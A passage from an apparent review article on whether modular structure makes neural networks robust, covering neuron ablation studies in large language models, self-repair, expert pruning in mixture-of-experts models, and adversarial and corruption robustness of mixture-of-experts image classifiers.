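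A fair test could therefore rescale each network to its flattest equivalent form before comparing them. Vardhan takes a related approach to studying performance on new data, proving that the flattest solutions do well for a class of two-layer networks when the training labels contain little noise. A fair test could instead use relative noise, as long as the units within each layer have similar scales. Hamidi and colleagues' results with relative weight noise are consistent with the conjecture, but the two designs differed in too many other ways to attribute the broader region to modularity.

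## What happens when parts of a large language model are disabled?

Nobody designs the neurons of an ordinary large language model to form modules, and its training rewards only the prediction of the next token. If such a model nevertheless uses different neurons for grammar, arithmetic and social reasoning, damage to one ability should largely spare the others. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested this in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks from four domains, each of which corresponds to a separate network in the human brain:

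- Language (8 tasks), such as choosing between "is" and "are".
- Formal reasoning (20 tasks), which covers arithmetic, logic and short computer programs.
- Physical reasoning (9 tasks), such as whether a rubber duck floats.
- Social reasoning (9 tasks), such as how someone feels after losing a competition.

### Attribution patching

Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers. "The keys on the table", for example, needs "are", while "The key on the table" needs "is". To find the neurons responsible, a researcher could take one neuron at a time, give it the activation it has on the other prompt, and see how the answer changes. But even the smallest of the six models has 1.3 million neurons in its MLP blocks, so this would take 1.3 million runs for every pair. Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once:

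1. Run the model on the original prompt and record every neuron's activation.
2. Run it on the alternative prompt and record the activations again.
3. Use backpropagation to calculate how sensitive the answer is to each neuron. The answer is represented by $m$, the gap between the model's scores for the two possible continuations.
4. Multiply each neuron's change in activation by this sensitivity:

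$$\text{attribution}_i=\big(z_i^{\text{original}}-z_i^{\text{alternative}}\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

If a neuron has an activation of 3 after "keys" and 1 after "key", and each unit of activation adds 0.2 to the gap in favour of "are", its attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron that detects the plural equally well but has no influence on the verb scores zero. The method is a linear approximation, so it can be inaccurate for neurons whose effect levels off.

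Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Two sets of 2,000 neurons would therefore share about 460 neurons within a domain and about 120 across domains. Two random sets would share about two, so the domains are far from completely separate.

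Similar wording doesn't fully explain the pattern. Groups of tasks based on shared neurons matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Groups based on prompt similarity scored at most 0.39.

### Damage within and across domains

Overlap alone doesn't show what the neurons do, so Han and colleagues disabled the top neurons for one task and tested the model on another. For example, to test whether the addition neurons also matter for reading code, they ran a coding problem but replaced those neurons' activations with the ones they would have on the altered version of that problem. They never disabled a task's own top neurons to test that task, which avoids the most obvious form of the circularity problem.

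Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. The losses varied by domain:

| Domain of the disabled neurons | Loss on other tasks in that domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
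| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Formal reasoning counts most in the overall average because its 20 tasks account for about two thirds of the within-domain pairs. Weighting the four domains equally gives an average loss of 19.1 points. The difference between the two columns was not statistically significant for social reasoning.

A model's writing could show the same separation. When one model was asked about a rubber band left in a hot car, it gave correct physics in faulty grammar with its main language neurons disabled, and wrong physics in good grammar with its main physical reasoning neurons disabled instead.

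### Missing signals and misleading signals

The size of these losses depends heavily on how the researchers disabled the neurons. Counterfactual ablation replaces the neurons' activations with those from the altered problem, which removes information and also pushes the model toward the wrong answer. Han and colleagues compared this method in Qwen2.5-32B with setting the neurons to their average activation or to zero. The table shows the losses on other tasks in the same domain, in percentage points.

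| Domain | Counterfactual | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

With averages or zeros, tasks in other domains lost only 0.6 or 0.7 points, so the damage was still mostly limited to one domain. But the damage within that domain was also much smaller.

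The gap between methods can be so large because misleading signals can change the answer in many more cases than missing ones, even though they change the lead only twice as much. Suppose the correct answer leads by 10 points, 6 of which come from the disabled neurons. Without those neurons, it still leads by 4, so the model answers correctly. If the neurons instead add 6 points to the wrong answer, the correct one trails by 2, so the model answers incorrectly.

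The results with zeros are the better guide to the effect of a failed component or a pruned neuron. The headline figure of 25.9 is closer to what happens when a faulty component keeps sending wrong signals, like the units that Nande and colleagues forced on.

### Contained but concentrated damage

These results support modularity in one sense, because most of the damage stayed within a domain. But misleading signals in just 0.1% of neurons were enough to do heavy damage there. That damage came from targeting a task's top neurons. A random 0.1% of a model's neurons would include only one to three of them, so disrupting it would probably do much less harm.

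The damage was also less contained when more neurons were disabled. In Qwen2.5-32B, with the domains weighted equally, counterfactual ablation of the top 0.1% of neurons lowered performance by 18.3 points within a domain and 2.0 points outside it. With the top 5%, the losses were 43.0 and 16.6 points. The larger sets included more neurons shared by several domains.

Comparing the six models also gives mixed evidence on whether modularity improves robustness. OLMo-2-32B had the most separate domains, judged by the ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap. It lost the most within domains (26.4 points) and tied for the smallest loss across them (2.1). Llama-3.1-70B, one of the two models with the least separate domains, lost 18.2 and 2.8 points. But six models that also differ in size and training can't establish a trend, and part of this pattern is nearly automatic, because the more top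 neurons two tasks share, the more disabling one task's neurons also disables the other's.

The study doesn't include a monolithic model of equal ability, so it can't show whether separation makes a model more robust overall. The researchers did analyse GPT-2 small, which has only 124 million parameters, but this was to test whether their tasks and method would produce four domains in any model, even one that couldn't do the tasks.

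GPT-2 answered both versions of a problem correctly 77% of the time for language, but only 3% to 9% of the time for the three kinds of reasoning. Random guessing would score 25%, and GPT-2 did worse than that on reasoning because it usually preferred the same answer for both versions. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the kinds of reasoning from one another. This is good evidence that the separation in the larger models reflects how they solve the problems. However, it is only weak evidence about robustness, because GPT-2 had almost no reasoning ability to lose.

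### Weaker evidence of separation

Earlier studies found less separation, partly because they looked for it in different ways. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. It compared five tasks about the form of language, such as verb agreement, with five about its use, such as naming a country's capital.

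For each task, one study looked for a circuit, a small set of connections that can do the task almost alone. It replaced the activations of all other connections with those from an altered prompt and kept the smallest circuit that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance. Circuits for two form tasks had a median overlap of 15%, compared with 11% for a form task and a use task. Every circuit included all the model's MLP blocks, so disabling a whole block could harm every task even if the neurons inside it were specialized.

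The separation was clearer when Hanna and colleagues ran one task's circuit on another task. Circuits transferred poorly even within a group. A circuit for a form task typically recovered 11% of the model's performance on another form task, and a circuit for a use task recovered 14% on another use task. Between the groups, the figures were 1% and 5%.

The studies may disagree partly because they counted different numbers of neurons. Hanna and colleagues also built circuits out of neurons, but their circuits contained a much larger share of the model than the 0.1% that Han and colleagues used. When Han's group widened its selection from 0.05% to 5%, within-domain overlap fell from 5.4 times the cross-domain overlap to 1.4 times, so specialization seems to be concentrated in a few neurons.

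In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) selected units by their activity instead of their effect on the answer. They used a test from brain imaging to find units that respond more to sentences than to strings of made-up words. Setting the top 1% of these units to zero badly damaged language ability in all ten models they tested. For example, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool". When they zeroed a random 1% instead, four of the five models shown still completed the sentence correctly.

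The same approach gave mixed results for reasoning. Units chosen with hard and easy arithmetic problems were specialized in three of ten models, and units chosen with stories about false beliefs were specialized in four of ten. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with larger models, tested 11 language models and five models that also process images. Removing the selected units did not harm performance significantly more than removing random ones. On a set of mathematics problems, removing the least active units did the most harm.

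A unit that is active during a task may contribute little to the answer. This is also why Lange and colleagues found different modules with upstream scores than with downstream scores. Attribution patching takes into account each unit's effect on the answer, so its clearer results are not surprising.

Findings also conflict on how well models reason when their language units are disabled. AlKhamissi and colleagues state that a model without them can't do any task posed in words, whereas Han and colleagues found a loss of less than half a point in the other domains. The most likely explanation is that the two groups disabled different parts of the model. AlKhamissi and colleagues zeroed entries of the residual stream, which later layers read, while Han and colleagues changed neurons inside the MLP blocks. Hanna and colleagues add that a few units have activations up to 20 times larger than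 others in their layer. A search based on activity tends to select these units, and zeroing them can wreck a model whatever their function.

### Self-repair

Later layers may make up for an ablated component, so a small drop in performance doesn't prove that the component was doing little. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. They compared each attention layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that score falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output from another prompt.

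For most layers, the total effect was smaller than the layer's own contribution, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose information they needed. After an attention layer was disabled, a later one often contributed more than before. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. For example, disabling a layer that contributes 10 points might lower the score by only 3.

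Because other layers can compensate for a disabled component, ablation scores are a misleading guide to what that component normally does. They are still the right measure of robustness to that ablation, since they include any compensation, but they don't show how well the model would perform if the compensating layers failed too. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) therefore removes one set of components first, then looks for others whose removal has become more harmful. On a task in which GPT-2 must identify who received an object, this method found the known backup components.

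It is unclear why models can compensate for disabled parts. Researchers first suspected dropout, since it prepares a network for missing units, but McGrath and colleagues found the effect in a model trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traced part of the effect to normalization, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. If removing a component shrinks the stream, normalization enlarges whatever remains.

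Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of the apparent repair is already present before any damage. They studied four models that had to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict, and other components worked against them. The researchers varied the strength $\lambda$ of the main neurons' signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much each of the other components supported the correct verdict:

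$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is the part of the component's contribution that doesn't depend on the main signal, and $\gamma$ is a fixed number. If $\gamma$ is negative, the component is a counterweight, which opposes the main signal. Suppose the main signal contributes $5\lambda$ to the verdict and a counterweight contributes $-2\lambda$. Normally $\lambda = 1$ and the total is 3. Removing the main signal sets $\lambda$ to 0 and brings the total to 0, so the ablation shows a loss of 3 instead of 5. The counterweight appears to have repaired 2 points of damage, but its contribution only went from $-2$ to 0 because the signal it depends on was removed.

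The straight line fitted 68 of the 81 components that the main neurons could influence, and 52 of these were counterweights. It also predicted the effects of intermediate signal strengths not used in the fit. The evidence comes mainly from one simple task, so other mechanisms may matter elsewhere. Where this explanation holds, the counterweight reduces the effect of the damage only because it also reduces the signal in the intact model. No spare component takes over the lost function, so self-repair is not redundancy in the usual sense.

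### Removing experts

Mixture-of-experts models are modular by design, and engineers often remove some of the experts to save memory. When an expert is missing, the router sends its tokens to others, so each token still passes through the usual number of experts. Removal works only if the remaining experts can process those tokens well.

A few experts appear irreplaceable. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B made the model produce repetitive, useless text. These "super experts" produce extremely large activations. Without them, the model responded to mathematics problems by repeating fragments of the question, but it reasoned normally when the researchers instead removed last-layer experts with unusual activations. The super experts were the same in the base model and in two versions with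 further training, so they seem to arise early.

Most other experts are easier to spare, if the engineer chooses well. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) compared ways of choosing which experts to keep. In one test, the intact model scored 97.9%, and the pruned versions scored as follows:

| Method of choosing the experts to keep | 32 kept per layer | 48 kept per layer | 64 kept per layer |
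|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.4% | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| By how often the model uses them | 26.5% | 56.9% | 74.9% |
| REAP, a published pruning method | 75.9% | 93.7% | 96.6% |

Removing experts at random is disastrous here, but the language models that Qin and colleagues damaged tolerated the loss of random units fairly well. An obvious difference is the scale of the damage, since removing a large share of the experts at random is likely to remove at least one that is irreplaceable, if the model has any. If a model has three such experts and loses a random half of all its experts, the chance that all three survive is only one in eight. If it loses a single random expert out of 6,144, the chance that it loses one of the three is about one in 2,000.

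The choice of which experts to remove matters even when the cut is small. *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* (2026) reduced Mixtral from eight experts per layer to six. Using REAP to select the experts preserved 98% of the model's accuracy, while the paper's own method, designed to treat different subjects fairly, preserved only 63%.

A model can work without many of its experts even if the experts don't have separate functions. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) removed about half of the experts from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, without reducing its performance. Accuracy followed much the same curve in every subject, which suggests that the experts are generally redundant rather than grouped by subject. However, the paper used general text to choose which experts to keep, which favours general experts over specialists.

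A single expert can also contain both neurons that matter to a model's performance and neurons that can be removed with little loss. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) removed a quarter of the individual neurons inside the experts of six models, and the models kept 91% to 98% of their original performance.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from Wang and colleagues, who removed three quarters of the experts from EMO, the mixture of experts trained to be more modular, and from a standard one. EMO's performance fell far less. But the researchers kept the experts most relevant to each test. If a fault removed those experts instead, the more modular model could lose more performance.

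## Do modular architectures withstand adversarial and corrupted inputs?

Altering an image, unlike removing an expert, can affect every module at once, so separating the modules offers little protection. Modularity could help in other ways, such as by making each module less sensitive to changes in its input or by using a separate module for each type of corruption. Most of the evidence comes from mixtures of experts that classify images, and much of it depends on how strong the attacks were.

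### Following the gradient

The simplest adversarial attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step based on the gradient, which is how much the loss changes with each pixel:

$$x' = x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x),y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $f(x)$ is the network's output, $y$ is the correct label and $\ell$ is the loss. Each pixel value moves up or down by $\epsilon$, whichever raises the loss. For small images, researchers often set $\epsilon$ to 8/255, or about 3% of the range from black to full brightness.

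Such small changes can matter because their effects on the network's output add up. Suppose a network's score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a small colour image, and each weight is 0.01 or −0.01. Shifting every value by 8/255 in the harmful direction changes the score by 0.96. If each value is instead raised or lowered at random by the same amount, the score typically changes by only 0.017, because most of the effects cancel out.

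Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger attack that takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and keeps every pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value. AutoPGD also adjusts the step size as it goes. AutoAttack combines several attacks, including one that doesn't use gradients, and counts an image as correctly classified only if all of them fail.

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly. This usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues, 2022) found that adversarial training raised one classifier's error on unaltered ImageNet photographs from 19.3% to 51.7%.

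### What a Lipschitz constant bounds

A network's Lipschitz constant limits how much any change to the input can change the output. It is the smallest $L$ for which

$$|f(x')-f(x)|\le L\,\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

for every pair of inputs. Suppose the correct class leads the runner-up by 1 point, and both scores have a Lipschitz constant of 2. If the input moves by less than 0.25, the leading score falls by less than 0.5 and the other rises by less than 0.5, so the answer can't change. This guarantee holds against every attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

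A low constant is not enough by itself, because a network that gives every image the same scores has a constant of 0 but is useless.

### When a small change switches experts

In a sparse mixture of experts, the router sends each input only to the experts it ranks highest. Suppose an image of a cat is very close to the point where the router switches from expert A to expert B. Expert A gives "cat" a score of 0.9 and expert B gives it 0.2. A tiny change to the image can then lower the score from 0.9 to 0.2, so the mixture has no finite Lipschitz constant.

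*Robustifying Routers Against Input Perturbations for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Vision Transformers* (Kada, Yoshihashi and colleagues, 2025) describes such jumps as inherent to sparse mixtures. When the researchers trained the router to resist small input changes, ImageNet accuracy rose from 75.2% to 75.9% with one expert per input and from 75.8% to 76.3% with two.

To analyse the problem mathematically, Puigcerver and colleagues used a smooth mixture, which runs every expert and averages their outputs according to the router's probabilities. They showed that its Lipschitz constant is at most the largest constant of any expert plus a term for the router. With two experts and a router that is evenly split between them, the router's term is

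$$\tfrac14\,\big|f_1(x)-f_2(x)\big|\,\lVert s_1-s_2\rVert$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the experts' outputs and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the router's weights for each expert. If the outputs are 0.9 and 0.2 and the router's weights differ by a length of 10, the term is 1.75. If the two experts agree, it is 0 no matter how sharply the router switches. A mixture is therefore safer when its experts are redundant near the points where the router switches, even if they specialize elsewhere.

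The other part of the bound, the experts' own constants, depends on how the router divides the data. Puigcerver and colleagues compared linear experts with a single linear model, assuming that an attacker can't change the routing:

- Experts help when their data lie in perpendicular directions. Suppose the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) should both give an output of 1. A single model needs the weights (1, 1), which have a length of 1.41, and for a linear model this length is the Lipschitz constant. Two experts can use (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with a length of 1. With $E$ equally large experts, the constant falls by a factor of $\sqrt E$.
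- Experts can hurt when their data lie along the same direction. Suppose the inputs 1 and −1 should both give an output of 1. Two experts can use weights of 1 and −1, but the best single weight is 0. The single model has the lower constant, but only because it ignores the input and gets both answers wrong.

### The ImageNet comparison

Puigcerver and colleagues then tested a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and processes them much like a language model processes tokens. In the modular version, a set of 32 experts replaced every second feedforward layer, and the router sent each patch to two of them. They trained both versions on a private collection of about 300 million images, then on ImageNet.

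Without an attack, the mixture's error on ImageNet was 17.8%, compared with 19.3% for the ordinary (dense) model. Under a 40-step PGD attack, the mixture still had the lower error over a wide range of attack strengths. The same was true after adversarial training, when the errors on unaltered images were 49.8% for the mixture and 51.7% for the dense model. But the two models' errors rose similarly as the attack grew stronger, so the mixture was more accurate under attack at least partly because it was more accurate to begin with.

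The mixture needed 12.4 billion operations per image, 39% more than the dense model's 8.9 billion, so the paper is only roughly right that the two models use the same amount of computation.

In one layer, PGD attacks changed up to about a fifth of the expert selections, and AutoPGD attacks changed up to about half. The mixture still kept its lead, which suggests that experts give similar outputs near the points where the routing switches between them. This is the favourable case in the theory. Another attack, adapted to the routing, tried to overload some experts, which can make them ignore part of the image, but it worked no better than the ordinary attack.

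### Modularity or more parameters?

A mixture with 32 experts has far more weights than the dense model it replaces, and size alone may make a network more robust. Puigcerver and colleagues cite Bubeck and Sellke's theorem that a network with $P$ parameters that fits $N$ training examples of dimension $D$ has a Lipschitz constant of at least about $\sqrt{ND/P}$. Quadrupling the parameters halves this minimum, although the network's actual constant may be much higher. The minimum is the same for modular and monolithic networks with the same number of parameters and the same training data.

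The experiments don't clearly favour either explanation. A larger dense model roughly matched the mixture both with and without an attack, so modularity wasn't necessary for that level of robustness. The dense model did need more computation, at 17.9 billion operations per image. Adding experts improved robustness on the private dataset up to 16 experts. On ImageNet, all mixtures with more than two experts did about equally well, so neither extra parameters nor finer specialization helped there.

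*Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* compares mixtures and dense networks with equal numbers of parameters. It finds that using only a few experts at a time filters out noise, so the mixtures make smaller errors. This is better evidence for modularity itself, but the theory assumes that the inputs have a hidden modular structure, and the noise is not adversarial.

A useful control would be a mixture that assigns inputs to experts by a fixed random rule. It would have almost the same number of parameters and use the same amount of computation, but would not learn which inputs to send to which expert.

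### Hidden gradients

Hard routing can also make a mixture look robust when it isn't. In the example with the two cat scores, suppose each expert's output is constant near the switching point. The gradient is then zero, so a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow, even though a tiny step would lower the score from 0.9 to 0.2. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) calls this gradient masking, which means that adversarial images still exist but the network's gradients no longer help find them.

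*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences presented at a leading conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The paper lists three causes: steps with missing or incorrect gradients, randomness when the network runs, and gradients that become extremely small or large. A hard router can cause the first, and a router with added random noise can cause the second.

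An attacker can fool a network that has a hard router by replacing the router with a smooth average of the experts, using that version's gradient to craft an adversarial image, and then giving the image to the real network. If the network behaves randomly, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs.

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists some checks for gradient masking. An attack with many steps should work better than one with a single step, and more steps or a larger $\epsilon$ should make it more successful. If the attack can change the input without limit, it should succeed every time. But passing such tests does not prove that a defence works. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a defence that passes a popular five-point checklist even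 though its robustness comes mainly from hidden gradients.

### Training the router and experts in turn

An attacker can fool a mixture-of-experts network by misleading either the router or the experts it selects. *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied these two attacks separately. Each layer of the image network had two experts, each with half of the layer's channels. A router chose one expert per layer for each image, so different images could take different paths through the network.

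With ordinary training, the mixture's accuracy on CIFAR-10 images fell to 0% under a 50-step PGD attack with $\epsilon=8/255$. Adversarially training only the routers raised this to 37.6%, while a dense network the size of one path reached 47.7%. The mixture with adversarially trained routers kept its original routing on 76% of the attacked images but still misclassified more than half of those, so the experts were vulnerable even when the routing did not change. Adversarially training the experts improved overall accuracy but made the routers more vulnerable to attack, because they no longer matched the experts.

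The AdvMoE method alternates between training the routers against attacks while the experts stay fixed and training the experts while the routers stay fixed. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18. All four networks had adversarial training.

| Network | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dense network | 83.0% | 50.1% | 44.7% |
| Small dense network | 80.2% | 48.1% | 42.2% |
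| Mixture, ordinary adversarial training | 78.8% | 45.6% | 40.4% |
| Mixture, AdvMoE | 80.2% | 51.8% | 45.1% |

With ordinary adversarial training, the mixture of experts was less robust than a dense network the size of one of its paths. Training with AdvMoE made it slightly more robust than the full dense network, while using 72% less computation per image. The experts are made from the full network's channels, so this small lead doesn't come from having many more parameters. It might come partly from the training method, since AdvMoE makes two rounds of updates for every one in ordinary adversarial training.

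AdvMoE's lead also depends on the attack. In a wider network, it beat the full dense network by 4.0 points under PGD but by only 0.8 under AutoAttack. Chen and colleagues report no attack that smooths out the hard routing, so even 0.8 may be too high. AdvMoE's clearest benefit is roughly matching a dense network's robustness with much less computation, though it fell short on ImageNet with ResNet-18, scoring 43.3% under PGD compared with 44.6% for the full dense network.

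Adding experts did not always improve robustness, which could fall with ten experts per layer. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of protecting a router with so many possible paths.

### One expert can beat the mixture

In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) used larger experts, replacing whole blocks of layers in ResNets with sets of experts, usually four. They tested these networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, and compared them with the same networks without experts. The attacks were 20-step PGD and AutoPGD, neither adapted to the routing.

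The experts improved robustness little or not at all with ordinary training. With adversarial training, the best mixtures were more robust than the baseline and equally accurate on unaltered images. One set of experts near the end of the network was enough, and adding a second did not consistently help. Robustness fell when there were more than eight experts.

In part of the study by Pavlitska and colleagues, the most robust networks used a single expert and so were not modular when they ran. Some of the mixtures were trained with a penalty called the switch loss, which is meant to spread inputs across the experts, but the router still sent most inputs to very few of them. The researchers then turned off the router and sent every image through one fixed expert. In three of five mixtures, some experts were more robust alone than the whole mixture, with accuracy under PGD attack up to 7.5 points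 above the baseline. In the mixtures with 4 and 16 experts, the accuracy of these single experts under attack reached about 25%.

The researchers suggest that these experts became robust because they received most of the adversarial training. If so, the benefit came from concentrating the training rather than dividing the work. Part of the lead may be luck, because the comparison picks the best of up to 32 experts. Hidden gradients probably don't explain the lead, since a fixed expert has no hard switch to hide them.

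### The dual-model approach

Robust networks usually lose accuracy on ordinary images. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, tried to avoid this by combining two mixtures, a standard one $F_S$ and a robust one $F_R$:

$$F_D(x)=(1-\alpha)\,F_S(x)+\alpha\,F_R(x)$$

On CIFAR-10, each mixture had four complete ResNet-18 networks as experts and a router that chose one of them. The researchers trained the robust mixture adversarially, with an extra penalty if an attack changed the output of the router's second-choice expert. This penalty reduces the harm when an attack makes the router switch experts. They trained the dual model's two mixtures separately in one version and then trained them further together in another.

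The attacks targeted the complete model and, separately, its parts: the router and the experts in a single mixture, or the standard and robust halves of a dual model. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, with $\epsilon=8/255$ for the attacks and $\alpha=0.7$ for the dual models.

| Model | No attack | PGD, whole model | AutoAttack, whole model | AutoAttack, weakest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard mixture | 92.1% | 52.5% | 14.3% | 3.0% |
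| Robust mixture | 77.8% | 69.1% | 54.4% | 54.8% |
| Dual model, trained separately | 89.8% | 67.8% | 33.6% | 14.3% |
| Dual model, trained together | 92.3% | 74.6% | 54.6% | 45.6% |

The first row is a clear sign of hidden gradients. PGD left 52.5% accuracy when it targeted the whole model but only 3.1% when it targeted the experts alone. Attacking the whole model should be at least as effective, because an attacker with access to it can always use an image designed to fool only the experts. The router evidently prevented PGD from finding images that fool the model.

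The same reasoning applies to the dual model. The jointly trained version scored 74.6% when PGD targeted the whole model but 45.6% on images designed to fool its standard half, so its accuracy against the best attack is at most 45.6%. This upper bound is still close to AdvMoE's 44.2% under AutoAttack in the same study, and the dual model was far more accurate than AdvMoE on unaltered images (92.3% compared with 76.8%).

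Zhang and colleagues also tried an attack adapted to the routing, which replaced the hard choice of expert with a smooth average. This attack reduced the standard mixture's accuracy from 52.5% to 46.0%, still far above 3.1%, so smoothing alone didn't reveal most of the weakness. They report it only for single mixtures, not for the dual model. Every model in the comparison was a mixture, so the study shows how to train mixtures but not whether they are more robust than monolithic networks.

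Researchers can avoid the problem of weak attacks by proving that no attack within a given limit succeeds. Zhang and colleagues derive such a limit from the Lipschitz constants of the router and experts, but the accuracies they report come from testing against attacks. *CertMoE* (2026) seeks guarantees for mixture-of-experts language models through a routing-aware form of randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and uses the most common answer.

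### Nine experts for different attacks

In *Divided We Fall*, Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025) trained nine ResNet-18 experts, one on ordinary images, four on FGSM images and four on PGD images. They then trained all nine together with a soft gate, which runs every expert and averages the outputs.

They compared this network with single ResNet-18 networks and two other mixtures, AdvMoE and Synergy-of-Experts (SoE). The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. The FGSM attack used $\epsilon=0.03$, and the PGD attack used 50 steps and $\epsilon=8/255$ (about 0.031).

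| Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 92.4% | 41.0% | 37.0% |
| ResNet-18, trained on FGSM | 89.2% | 48.4% | 58.1% |
| ResNet-18, trained on PGD | 88.0% | 41.5% | 58.3% |
| SoE | 81.7% | 60.3% | 62.3% |
| AdvMoE | 88.3% | 40.9% | 44.0% |
| Nine experts with soft gate | 91.2% | 74.8% | 64.4% |

The nine-expert network did best under both attacks and lost little accuracy on ordinary images. But the PGD attack seems to have been too weak. It used 50 steps and a larger $\epsilon$, yet it reduced accuracy less than a single FGSM step did for four of the six networks. It also left an undefended ResNet-18 with 37% accuracy, while Chen and colleagues' undefended mixture fell to 0% under 50 steps at the same $\epsilon$.

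Meymani and Razavi-Far argue that hidden gradients don't explain their results, because a soft gate has no hard switch, their attacks follow gradients through the gate and all the experts, and accuracy falls as the attacks get stronger. These are good reasons, but Popovic and colleagues' counterexample shows that the expected drop in accuracy under stronger attacks isn't enough to rule out hidden gradients. Meymani and Razavi-Far's "adaptive" attack doesn't rule them out either. It is designed to average gradients over random runs, but the network isn't random and they used only one run, so the attack was effectively ordinary PGD. They report no AutoAttack results.

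The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of modularity, because the nine-expert network has about nine times the parameters and computation of a single ResNet-18 and trained on a wider range of attacks. Meymani and Razavi-Far left testing each design choice separately for future work. Comparing the network with an average of nine adversarially trained networks, with no gate, would show whether choosing between specialists helps.

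### Combinations of corruptions

Hidden gradients are not a concern with ordinary corruptions, such as blur and noise. Puigcerver and colleagues cite an earlier study in which mixtures of experts were more robust than dense networks to corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But real images can have several corruptions at once, in combinations that may not have appeared in the network's training data.

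Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, tested whether modules help networks handle combinations of corruptions. The images were handwritten characters, CIFAR-10 photographs and faces. They used six corruptions: changed contrast, blur, random noise, inverted colours, a quarter turn and a swirl. They trained the networks on clean images and on images with one corruption each, then tested them on 160 ordered combinations of two to six corruptions.

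They compared three approaches:

- A monolithic network trained on all seven kinds of image.
- The same network with an added penalty that encouraged it to represent an image in the same way whatever its corruption.
- A modular network. The researchers first trained a base network on clean images and froze it. For each corruption, they then trained a module to turn the base network's internal representation of a corrupted image into that of the clean image. If a test image was blurred and inverted, they inserted the blur module and the inversion module.

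In the main results, the modular network had the highest average accuracy in every case except faces with two corruptions, where the monolithic network with the added penalty did slightly better. Both monolithic approaches were well above chance with two corruptions but rarely above it with five or six. The penalty helped only slightly, even though many methods for handling unfamiliar images rely on the same idea.

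The modular network's advantage varied considerably with the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices. The researchers ran three seeds for each dataset and chose to report the one that gave "the most pedagogical results". With another seed, the modular network did better on CIFAR-10 images with five corruptions but substantially worse on faces. The monolithic networks' results varied much less across seeds.

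Most of this variation came from where the modules were placed. For each corruption, the researchers briefly trained a module at every possible position between layers and kept the one with the highest accuracy on images with that corruption alone. Positions that scored almost equally well on this test could perform very differently on combined corruptions, so a developer who can test only on single corruptions could easily choose a bad position. The order of the modules also matters, because blurring an image and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise and then blurring it.

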